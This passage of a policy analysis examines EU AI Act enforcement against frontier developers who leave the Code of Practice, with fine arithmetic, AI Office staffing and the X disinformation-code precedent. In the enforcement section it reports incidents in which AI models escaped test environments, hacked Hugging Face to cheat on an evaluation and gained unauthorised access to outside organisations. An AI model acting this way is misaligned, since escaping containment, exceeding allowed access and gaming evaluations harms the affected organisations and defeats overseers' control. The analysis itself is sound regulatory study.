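Fines are the last step. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

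- It breached the provisions of the Act that apply to it.
- It failed to answer a request for information, or answered it wrongly, incompletely or misleadingly.
- It failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.
- It failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

Only the first requires the Commission to prove that the developer's safety work was inadequate. The others punish obstruction, which is much easier to prove, and they let the Office act against a secretive non-signatory before understanding its model. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company did not answer a request, the Commission would send a second one, and the company would risk a fine if it ignored that too.

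In an emergency the Commission can skip most of this. The procedural regulation allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not include this power, so a developer that received such an order would probably argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not contain.

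### The 2026 amendments and the weight of the Code

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change these powers. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and none are in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

The amendments clarified who supervises products built on the models. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI Office is responsible when one company has developed both the model and the AI system that uses it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, border management and finance. If Meta launches an agent in the EU that runs on its own model, the AI Office will generally supervise both. A developer outside the Code therefore has fewer chances to exploit differences between authorities.

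When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to consider the gravity and duration of the breach and to take account of commitments made in a code of practice. Article 101 doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The Commission has said that commitments a signatory has carried out may lower it. A signatory that broke a commitment has a weaker claim to leniency, and the Commission could cite the commitment as evidence that the company knew what it ought to do. If a developer has withdrawn from the code, the date of the breach presumably matters, because the developer would have no current commitments to offer in mitigation of a later breach.

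### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks. Mätzler reports that its first formal letters, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. He infers from them that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way.

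Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission's letters contained questions about how companies protect their models from theft, by people or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not write to every provider about safety, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

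The EU AI Office then also sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after their models attacked other organisations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says that the Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

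The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) relayed a report that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies".

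The Commission has not publicly taken any step against a developer for being outside the Code. Some of the August letters may have gone to non-signatories, but Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether it had received one. The two companies closest to formal proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed the whole Code. Both had disclosed serious incidents, while Meta had not been linked to a comparable one, so the contrast doesn't show that the Office is lenient towards non-signatories. The two cases do show that signing gives a developer little protection once a serious problem is visible.

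### What the threat of a fine is worth

The fine is capped at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the cap is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of sales. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million cap applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. The cap is therefore largest relative to turnover for small companies, which are unlikely to train frontier models.

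A developer deciding whether to comply will discount the maximum fine by the chance of paying it. The Commission has to detect a breach and then decide to punish it. The table multiplies invented probabilities for these two steps and applies the result to the maximum fine and to a $300 million fine, which is one fifth of the maximum.

| Chance of detection | Chance of a fine once detected | Combined chance | Expected penalty at the cap | Expected penalty at one fifth of the cap |
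|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2% | $30 million | $6 million |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | $135 million | $27 million |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | $375 million | $75 million |
| 80% | 75% | 60% | $900 million | $180 million |

The expected penalty varies thirtyfold between the first row and the last, although the law is the same in both. The Commission can double the chance of detection by hiring people, without asking legislators to amend the Act, and this raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine would.

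These figures measure the incentive to obey the Act. The incentive to stay in the Code is only E, the extra expected penalty a developer faces outside it. E is usually much smaller because signatories risk fines too.

Suppose a developer outside the Code faces a 10% yearly chance of a $300 million fine, for an expected penalty of $30 million a year. As a signatory, it would face an 8% chance of a $240 million fine, for an expected penalty of $19.2 million. The chance is lower because the Office understands the developer's methods better and worries less, and the fine is lower because the developer's commitments count in its favour. The difference, E, gives the developer a $10.8 million reason not to leave, which is less than 1% of the headline fine of $1.5 billion.

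E can even be negative. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, which officials check for breaches. If that raises the chance of a fine inside the Code from 8% to 12.5%, the expected penalty is $30 million both inside and outside, and E is zero. If the chance rises above 12.5%, a developer reduces its expected fines by leaving. The Office can prevent this by scrutinizing companies that file less at least as closely, as the Commission has indicated it will.

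An E of about $11 million is enough to keep a developer in the Code if following it costs only a few million dollars more than the alternatives. But suppose a measure in the Code delays a major release by two weeks and costs $200 million in profit, while proving compliance another way and the loss of reputation together cost $10 million. E would then have to exceed $190 million. With fines of $300 million, the chance of a fine would have to be more than 63 percentage points higher outside the Code than inside, and even with fines at the cap, it would have to be about 13 points higher. Fines can therefore keep a developer in the Code when the burden is paperwork, but probably not when it is a delayed launch, unless the Act itself requires the same delay.

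A restriction on sales can cost more than any fine. If the developer earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, or $10 billion a year, it would lose $5 billion in sales over six months off the market, and $2 billion in profit at a 40% margin. The Commission could restrict sales without proving intent or negligence, which Article 101 requires only for fines. But a recall would also hurt European customers, and some developers keep models out of the EU voluntarily, so officials would presumably hesitate to order one unless the danger was serious.

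### Staff and expertise

Before the powers took effect, Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites a Commission official's figures of 145 staff in the AI Office, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two enforcement units, with about 40 more positions expected in 2027.

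If its 38 people each work 220 days a year, the unit has 8,360 working days. Assuming a thorough evaluation takes ten people 13 weeks, or 650 working days, the unit could carry out about a dozen a year, with no time for other work. That is far too few to check every release by every developer. But investigating one frontier developer that has left the Code would take only about 8% of the unit's year, and there are few such developers.

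Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, drew the same conclusion. She told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models, and that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". The Office also has some outside help through the Scientific Panel, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these against a non-signatory, because the Office would otherwise see only the developer's own filings.

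In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that providers still decide for themselves what counts as "safe", what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose that these are choices they made. More staff would not solve this problem. She proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. The problem is greater outside the Code, because signatories at least make these choices within a common set of measures. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier companies. This would give officials better access but, on her argument, would not by itself give them a standard to judge by.

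### Slow procedures

The procedural regulation sets no deadline for a decision. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, allow it at least 21 days to reply and give it access to the file. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. If the exchange of questions takes four months, an evaluation six and the proceedings another twelve, the decision would come almost two years after the first letter, and a court case could add several more years.

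By then the developer will have replaced the model, probably more than once. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin said that a provider can claim to have fixed the problem, or to have shut the model down and switched to another. He would rather ask which powers can prevent the next incident, and suggested clarifying whether regulators can restrict a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem. He also suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, but that would not work on a developer that has left it.

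Delay does less to protect the company from fines. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A developer therefore can't escape a fine for past conduct by leaving the Code, or even the market. Delay may also raise the maximum fine for a fast-growing company. If "the preceding financial year" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, the maximum fine for a developer whose turnover grows from $20 billion to $50 billion during the case would rise from $600 million to $1.5 billion.

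### Companies with little to lose in Europe

The Commission can have its fines collected in the member states, which is enough for a company such as Meta that has offices, customers and advertising income there. Collecting a fine is harder when a developer sells access to its model from abroad and has no assets in Europe, because American and Chinese courts can't be expected to enforce a European regulatory fine. Such a developer must appoint a representative, which gives the Commission a point of contact but few assets to seize.

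The Commission could instead restrict the company's access to the EU market, a threat that works as long as the company wants European customers. It works poorly for models whose weights anyone can download, including many from the Chinese developers that have not signed the Code. A recall would stop the developer from distributing new copies, and European businesses that use the model might drop it, but copies already downloaded would keep running.

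### Pressure from Washington

When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier developers outside China are American, so any large fine under the AI Act is likely to provoke the same reaction. A developer that expects the Commission to give way to this pressure will think a fine unlikely, even if the law allows one.

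The groups behind the letter that Touzet helped to organise replied that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where they are appropriate. The Commission has used them in some cases. It announced the Google fine despite earlier criticism from the Trump administration, and it has fined X under its law on online platforms. Uuk's newsletter cites a *Financial Times* report that, since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Brussels has hoped that a weakened president will be easier to deal with. It is too early to tell whether this makes the Commission more willing to fine an American AI developer.

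Pressure from Washington lowers E only if it lowers the expected penalty more outside the Code than inside, or lowers both by the same proportion. If it halved everyone's chance of a fine in the earlier example, E would fall from $10.8 million to $5.4 million. If Washington defended only companies that had publicly refused the Code, E would fall much further.

### Incidents during internal testing

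The most discussed legal doubt is whether the Act covers what a model does before its release. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question when it reported the Commission's enquiries, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also noted that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is a product law built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that applying it to an unreleased model "raises complex interpretive questions".

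The Commission says the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September, "The AI Act is fully enforced," and added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

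The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose, since a duty to contain dangerous models would do little good if it began only after they could escape. The procedural regulation also supports this reading, because an interim order preventing a model from reaching the market only makes sense if the model isn't on the market yet. But the Commission wrote that regulation, and a court will give more weight to the Act. The Commission's case is stronger where a company later sells the model that caused the incident, and weakest for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory.

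A developer outside the Code could exploit this doubt more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised in the Code to reassess their risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards if the risks become unacceptable, so the Commission can ask whether they did so even while lawyers dispute the research exemption. Norvane has made no such promise and could contest whether the Act applied at all. The Commission has already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If the Commission penalises OpenAI for failing to report and the Court upholds the decision, non-signatories will also lose much of this defence.

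## The precedent of Twitter and the EU disinformation code

The best evidence of how the Commission handles a company's withdrawal from a code comes from outside AI. In May 2023 Twitter, renamed X two months later, left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Two and a half years after it left, the Commission fined the company €120 million for breaching a law that applied whether or not it stayed in the code.

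The disinformation code dates from 2018, and its members include online platforms, advertising firms, fact-checkers and campaign groups. According to *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), the 2022 version contains 44 commitments divided into 128 measures, and the largest platforms report on them every six months using a common template. Each member chooses which measures to accept. When Twitter left, the code was still self-regulation, and platforms' legal duties came from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA has its strictest rules for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

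### From an empty report to a fine

Twitter stopped following the code before it left. In early 2023 it was the only major platform that did not send the Commission a complete report, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says*. Mündges and Park found information missing on every measure they graded, many blank sections, and text that seemed to be copied from Twitter's website. Anyone could see these gaps because the reports were public.

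The formal exit followed about three months later. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, announced it on Twitter late on Friday 26 May 2023. Twitter had not yet confirmed the withdrawal the next day, according to DW's *EU* (2023). Breton wrote "You can run but you can't hide" and added that "obligations remain", but the DSA's duties did not apply to Twitter until 25 August. For three months, neither the code nor those duties bound the company.

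| Date | Event | Time since Twitter left |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2023 | Breton announces the withdrawal | |
| 25 August 2023 | The DSA's duties start to apply to X | 3 months |
| December 2023 | The Commission opens formal proceedings | almost 7 months |
| 12 July 2024 | The Commission sends X its preliminary findings | 13½ months |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million | 30 months |
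| 15 July 2026 | The Commission accepts X's corrective plan | almost 38 months |
| 24 September 2026 | The United States asks to support X in court | 40 months |
| January 2027 | X's deadline for carrying out the plan | almost 44 months |

The proceedings took about two years from opening to fine. The Commission took seven months to reach the preliminary findings that Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA* describes, and almost 17 more to issue a decision. X's rights to reply and to see the file account for some of the wait. Since the longer stage came after the Commission had told X what it thought was wrong, more investigators would not necessarily have shortened the proceedings much.

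### What the Commission punished

The proceedings covered risk management, content moderation, deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, according to CDE Almería's *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission had studied X's first risk assessment, its transparency report and its answers to questions about illegal content after the Hamas attacks on Israel. It did not include X's withdrawal from the code among the grounds.

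The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) settled only the last three subjects. Fabbri (2026) reviews the evidence in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. The Commission objected under Article 25, which bans deceptive design, to X's sale of the blue checkmark, which once showed that Twitter had verified an account's identity. X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application.

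Article 39 requires a searchable archive of advertisements. The search tool in X's archive checked for updates 100 times, at two-second intervals, before delivering each report, so users waited 3 minutes and 20 seconds even for an empty one. Outside researchers searched the archive for advertisements that had been shown to a sample of French users and found only 58% of them.

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to public data. X approved no applications for this access before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of applications.

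Every very large platform has these duties, including those that stayed in the disinformation code, so X could have incurred the same fine had it remained a member. EU Reporter, which carried the Commission's announcement, reports that the amount was based on the nature of the breaches, their gravity in terms of affected users, and their duration.

The disinformation part of the case is still undecided. On the day of the fine, eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* noted that the Commission was still investigating illegal content and information manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in January 2026 that it had widened that investigation to X's recommender systems, which choose the posts that users see. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content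 violations* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the Commission had not completed the 2023 probe. By then the probe had been running for 31 months, longer than the time between Twitter's exit and the fine. The case has not yet settled whether a platform that drops a disinformation code breaks the law by doing too little about disinformation.

### The corrective plan and the appeal

X had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deceptive use of checkmarks and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches. It relabelled its "verified" accounts "premium". It also promised a better advertising archive, faster and free access to data for researchers, and terms of service that no longer ban eligible researchers from scraping public data.

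The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, considered this plan insufficient, mainly because of its weak auditing arrangements. The Commission still accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must take into account, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The regulators' doubts are a reason to wait for that audit before counting the fine as a success.

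X appealed in February 2026. The United States then applied to the EU's General Court to intervene on X's side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The department objects to how the Commission decided who was liable. Fabbri explains that the Commission addressed its decision to X's Irish company, two American parent companies and Elon Musk, using a theory from EU competition law to treat them as a single economic unit. The department argues that this ignores the legal separation between a company and its owners and extends EU jurisdiction too far. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission had "a very solid case", according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

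US Vice President Vance attacked the fine on X before the Commission had announced it, describing X's offence as "not engaging in censorship", Euronews (2025) reported. This was a poor description, since the case concerned checkmarks, an advertising archive and data for researchers. A few weeks after the fine, the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Breton. An official handling a developer's exit should expect the developer's government to describe the dispute in its own terms, and should have the legal grounds ready to publish. The Commission was slow to publish its grounds for fining X. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the decision in January 2026, and the Commission did not publish it until 22 May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

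### How the DSA connects a code to the law

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks and lists taking part in a code of conduct as one way to do so. Under Article 45, the Commission promotes such codes and can invite platforms to draw one up when a serious risk involves several of them.

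Under Article 37, a platform that joins a code must undergo a yearly independent audit of whether it keeps its commitments. If the auditors find a failing, the platform has a month to deal with their recommendations, as Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains. The group, a Berlin NGO, joined the disinformation code in 2023, so it has an interest in the code's success.

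The group reads recital 104 of the DSA to mean that a platform may breach the Act if it refuses to take part without a valid explanation, and that a platform that stays out must show that its own measures work at least as well. This probably overstates the recital's force. Recitals explain how to interpret a law and do not create duties, so the Commission would still have to prove that the platform had failed to reduce its risks under Article 35, although an unexplained refusal would help the Commission do so.

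None of this applied to the disinformation code when Twitter left, because the code only became a formal code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July 2025, more than two years later. The Commission could perhaps use X's absence since then as evidence in the open part of the case, but recital 104 has little to do with the original withdrawal.

The AI Act is stricter than the Digital Services Act with companies that stay out of a code, because Articles 53 and 55 require them to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. It is more lenient with companies that join, since it doesn't require a yearly outside audit of their commitments.

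### What the remaining members did

The change in the code's legal status gave the other platforms a reason to reconsider. On 22 January 2025 the Commission published the commitments these platforms were prepared to make under the new arrangement, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok stayed in the code but made fewer commitments.

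Democracy Reporting International compared these documents with those from 2022 and counted the measures each service had accepted. It treated four commitments as measures, which brought the total available to 132.

| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
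| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |
| All eleven | 845 | 581 | −31% |

Democracy Reporting International's earlier slides, *Analysis of CoP Commitments*, show Google Advertising dropping from 79 measures to 42. But they list 23 measures for it in the monitoring chapter, which contains only 13, so the later figure of 69, rather than 79, is probably right. The overall cut is 31% with either figure.

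The method gives every measure the same weight, whether it concerns funding fact-checkers or attending a working group. This makes the cut look smaller than it was, because the platforms mostly kept the administrative measures. They dropped 64% of the measures on fact-checking, 55% of those on political advertising and 52% of those on support for researchers. All of them abandoned the commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers for access to data.

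The count also includes some cuts that may have changed little in practice. TikTok and Google Advertising each dropped all 24 of their measures on political advertising, saying they don't allow such ads. Those 48 measures make up 18% of the total reduction. Democracy Reporting International replied that platforms still need to enforce a ban and report on it, and that political actors had got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections.

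The other explanations varied in quality. Google said the fact-checking commitment was not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way to reduce the risk on Search and YouTube, and referred to other tools without naming them. LinkedIn said fact-checking was disproportionate to its risk, although its own 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation as likely, critical and high-risk overall. LinkedIn also complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague to audit. Meta kept most of its fact-checking measures but reserved the right to review them once it introduced Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. TikTok would keep some of its fact-checking measures only if other platforms with similar services did the same.

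LinkedIn's complaint about audits was the most revealing. Democracy Reporting International considers it weak because the code's measures are more specific than the DSA and therefore easier to audit, but specific promises are also easier to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform has a 2% chance of failing the audit on each measure, independently of the others. With TikTok's original 114 measures, its chance of a clean audit would be 0.98^114, or about 10%. With 72, it would be about 23%. A company might therefore cut its promises just before auditors start to check them, even if it intends to continue the work.

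Legal weight cannot be the whole explanation. Agence Europe pointed out that the same platforms had just accepted the conversion of the EU's code on online hate speech into a DSA code. Much of what that code covers is already illegal, whereas disinformation is often lawful. Meta had also announced the end of its American fact-checking programme two weeks before the cuts became public.

### Whether members kept their promises

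A departure matters less if the companies that stay do little. Mündges and Park graded 859 pages of reports from early 2023, giving each measure 1 for poor, 2 for adequate or 3 for good. Google averaged 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, Microsoft 1.9 and Twitter 1.0, the lowest possible score. Excluding Twitter, 49% of the measures lacked some of the required descriptions and 58% lacked some of the required figures. The grades are fairly careful, since coders worked in pairs and the two researchers settled disagreements. But they reflect only what the companies reported, so a platform that did good work and described it badly could still get a low grade.

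In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) examined the reports for the first half of 2024 and checked some of the claims against outside sources. They rated four companies on eight commitments, giving 4 high ratings, 16 partial and 12 low. They rated Microsoft low on all eight, though they noted that its services have a different risk profile.

The fact-checkers these commitments were meant to help give a similar account. Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, surveyed 41 of them from 21 European countries in February 2025. Together they had 50 agreements with platforms, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram. On average, they rated their experience with Meta and Google good or fair, with Bing mostly poor, and with TikTok poor to very poor. Their main complaint was that they seldom learned what a platform did with their work. One said the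 only data available were in the transparency reports, "and we can't verify that it is accurate".

The survey can't be used to rank the companies precisely. Those ratings are based on only four agreements with TikTok and two with YouTube, and Botan warns that the sample is not statistically representative. Her ratings of the companies' reports also depend on judgement and timing. Google's work with fact-checkers received a high rating in the 2025 study but a partial one in the 2026 article, which also covered reports from early 2025. But all three studies found that membership led to partial compliance at best, and that outsiders had trouble verifying it.

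### Whether leaving made a difference

Nobody has measured how Twitter's exit affected disinformation on the platform, and it would be hard to do now. Twitter's last report before the exit already had the lowest possible score, so the score could not fall further. Twitter submitted no reports after it left, and the later studies cover only the companies that stayed. After taking over Twitter, Musk also cut thousands of jobs, including those of content moderators, and changed how verification worked. Any worsening after May 2023 may have come from those decisions rather than from the withdrawal, which was probably another result of the same change in policy.

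The loss of information is easier to show. Democracy Reporting International points out that the code's reports were the only public source of figures on how many researchers applied to platforms for data and how many succeeded. After leaving the code, X no longer had to include its figures in those reports. It had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024, but the public learned this only about 20 months later, when the House committee released the Commission's decision. If X had still been a member, it might have left the figure out, as Twitter did in 2023, but readers of its report could have seen that it was missing.

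X was the first company to receive a DSA fine, which fits the idea that leaving the code made enforcement more likely, but the European Commission has also acted against members. In November 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over the "For You" feed's effects on users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). On 3 December it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

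The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach the findings against Meta, compared with seven months for those against X. The kind of breach explains this difference better than membership does. Anyone can time a slow search tool, but judging whether a company has done enough about scams requires evidence about its whole system. The Commission has taken even longer on the comparable question of how X handles illegal content and manipulation.

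Evidence from the disinformation code is also mixed on whether companies stop complying before they formally withdraw. Twitter did, and Microsoft dropped half of its measures after scoring low on all eight commitments. But Google had earned high marks for its fact-checking work when it withdrew the relevant measures from Search and YouTube. An assessor therefore can't assume that a company only gives up commitments it wasn't keeping.

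### What carries over to AI developers

Twitter's blank report gave three months' warning of its withdrawal. A frontier developer might give a similar warning by sending late or thin model reports, but signatories of the Code send those to the AI Office, so outsiders would probably miss it. The Office could publish whether each signatory has filed on time, without revealing anything confidential.

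The Commission is likely to pursue breaches of the AI Act in the same order as it pursued X's. With X, it dealt first with duties whose breach outsiders could observe, and according to Fabbri it called some of the infringements "self-explanatory". The equivalents under the AI Act are a missing summary of training data or an unanswered request for information. Whether a developer has reduced systemic risk enough is closer to the part of X's case that remains open. If the Commission fines a developer that has left the Code, the first fine may well concern its paperwork, in which case it would not be a judgement on whether the developer's models are safe.

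The Commission fined X 27 months after the DSA's duties began to apply to the company. As a rough guide, if a developer left the Code in January 2027 and the Commission took as long, the fine would come in April 2029. The AI Office might be quicker, because its powers are already in force, the DSA case was the first of its kind, and it has fewer developers to supervise. It might also be slower, because it would be deciding its own first cases, about technology that is harder to test than an advertising archive.

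The January 2025 cuts would be harder to repeat under the Code. Members of the disinformation code could drop single measures, so LinkedIn could halve its commitments and remain a member. A signatory of the Code can formally drop only whole chapters. A company that objects to one measure may therefore be tempted to give up the whole chapter or quietly stop complying.

Dropping a commitment could also have a different legal effect for AI developers. A platform that dropped a measure before July 2025 kept it out of the yearly audits. If the Commission gave the Code general validity, the Code would also cover non-signatories, so a developer would gain much less by leaving beforehand.

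A company's risk reports can also leave out an entire product. In late 2025 and early 2026, users on X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the platform. She argues that X should have covered Grok because it was part of X's service or a related system. A developer outside the Code could similarly leave a model or product out of its gap analysis. Before assessing the measures in the analysis, an official should compare the models it covers with those the company offers in the EU.

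The Grok investigation also shows that an AI developer can face penalties in Europe under laws other than the AI Act. Whatever xAI signs, a chatbot inside a very large platform is subject to the DSA, whose maximum fine, as a share of turnover, is double the AI Act's.

The appeal could affect AI developers even more directly. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €1 billion and belongs to a group with a turnover of €50 billion. At 3%, the maximum fine is €30 million if only the developer's turnover counts and €1.5 billion if the whole group's does. The General Court will rule on the DSA, and the AI Act may be read differently. But if the judges reject the single economic unit approach in X's case, developers owned by large groups will have a good argument for the smaller figure.

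## Estimating what leaving costs in reputation and business

A developer that leaves the Code risks losing reputation and business as well as being fined. In the rule for when leaving pays, R stood for this loss, and its value of €5 million a year was invented. Nobody has published a measurement of R for an AI developer. An official can still estimate it in parts, because the people who might punish an exit see different things and can respond in different ways.

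### Who can punish an exit

| Audience | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | The Commission's list of signatories, and the documents the developer publishes or owes them by contract | Switch to a rival or demand guarantees |
| Public buyers | The same, plus the developer's answers in a tender | Score the developer lower or exclude it |
| Investors | Company filings and the press | Pay less for shares or charge more for loans |
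| Insurers | Confidential answers to their questionnaires | Raise the premium, exclude a risk or refuse cover |
| Staff | Much of what the company actually does | Resign, speak out or turn down a job offer |
| Other governments | Their own tests, if the developer allows them | Press the developer to join their scheme, restrict it or reward it |

Only staff can easily notice a quiet exit, because the other groups mostly react to whether the developer is still a signatory. An open withdrawal does more damage to the developer's reputation and business, although it is more honest and at least lets the AI Office know where to look.

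Business customers have the most money at stake but little reason to care whether a developer leaves the regime. A bank that buys access to a model wants it to be capable, cheap and secure. The Safety and Security chapter mainly protects the public from rare disasters, so the bank gets little of the benefit. The Transparency chapter matters more to customers, especially those that build products on the model and need its documentation.

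Public buyers could do more, because they can write conditions into a tender. EU procurement law limits this. A buyer that asks for a particular label must generally accept equivalent proof, so a non-signatory could submit its gap analysis instead. Public buyers also don't always favour the more cautious company. In early 2026, the US Department of War and Anthropic were in a dispute over limits that Anthropic had placed on military use of its models (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #69*). Anthropic risked government business by keeping a restriction.

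Staff may care most about safety, but their departures are hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, was resigning from Anthropic. He said both companies were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety. Evidently he was not reassured by the fact that both have signed the whole Code.

### How data protection codes make membership valuable

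The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives customers a legal reason to care whether a supplier has signed up to an approved code of conduct. For example, a hospital that wants to store patient records with a cloud company may, under Article 28, use only suppliers that offer "sufficient guarantees" of lawful processing. Under Article 28(5), a supplier's adherence to an approved code can help prove that it offers them. This saves the hospital some work checking the supplier, and the supplier can use its adherence to win the contract.

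Article 40 of the GDPR lets trade associations and similar bodies write codes of conduct. A national data protection authority must approve each code, and a code that covers several member states also goes to the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Article 41 provides for a separate monitoring body, which the authority accredits after checking its expertise, independence and complaint procedures. If a member breaks the code, the monitoring body must take appropriate action, which can include suspending or excluding the member, and must tell the authority what it did and why.

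Article 83(2)(j) requires authorities to consider adherence to a code when they decide whether to fine a company and how much. Their guidelines on fines allow leniency when the code's monitoring body has already dealt with the problem. Under the same guidelines, breaking the code may be evidence of negligence or intent. Signatories of the AI Code face a similar mix of benefit and risk.

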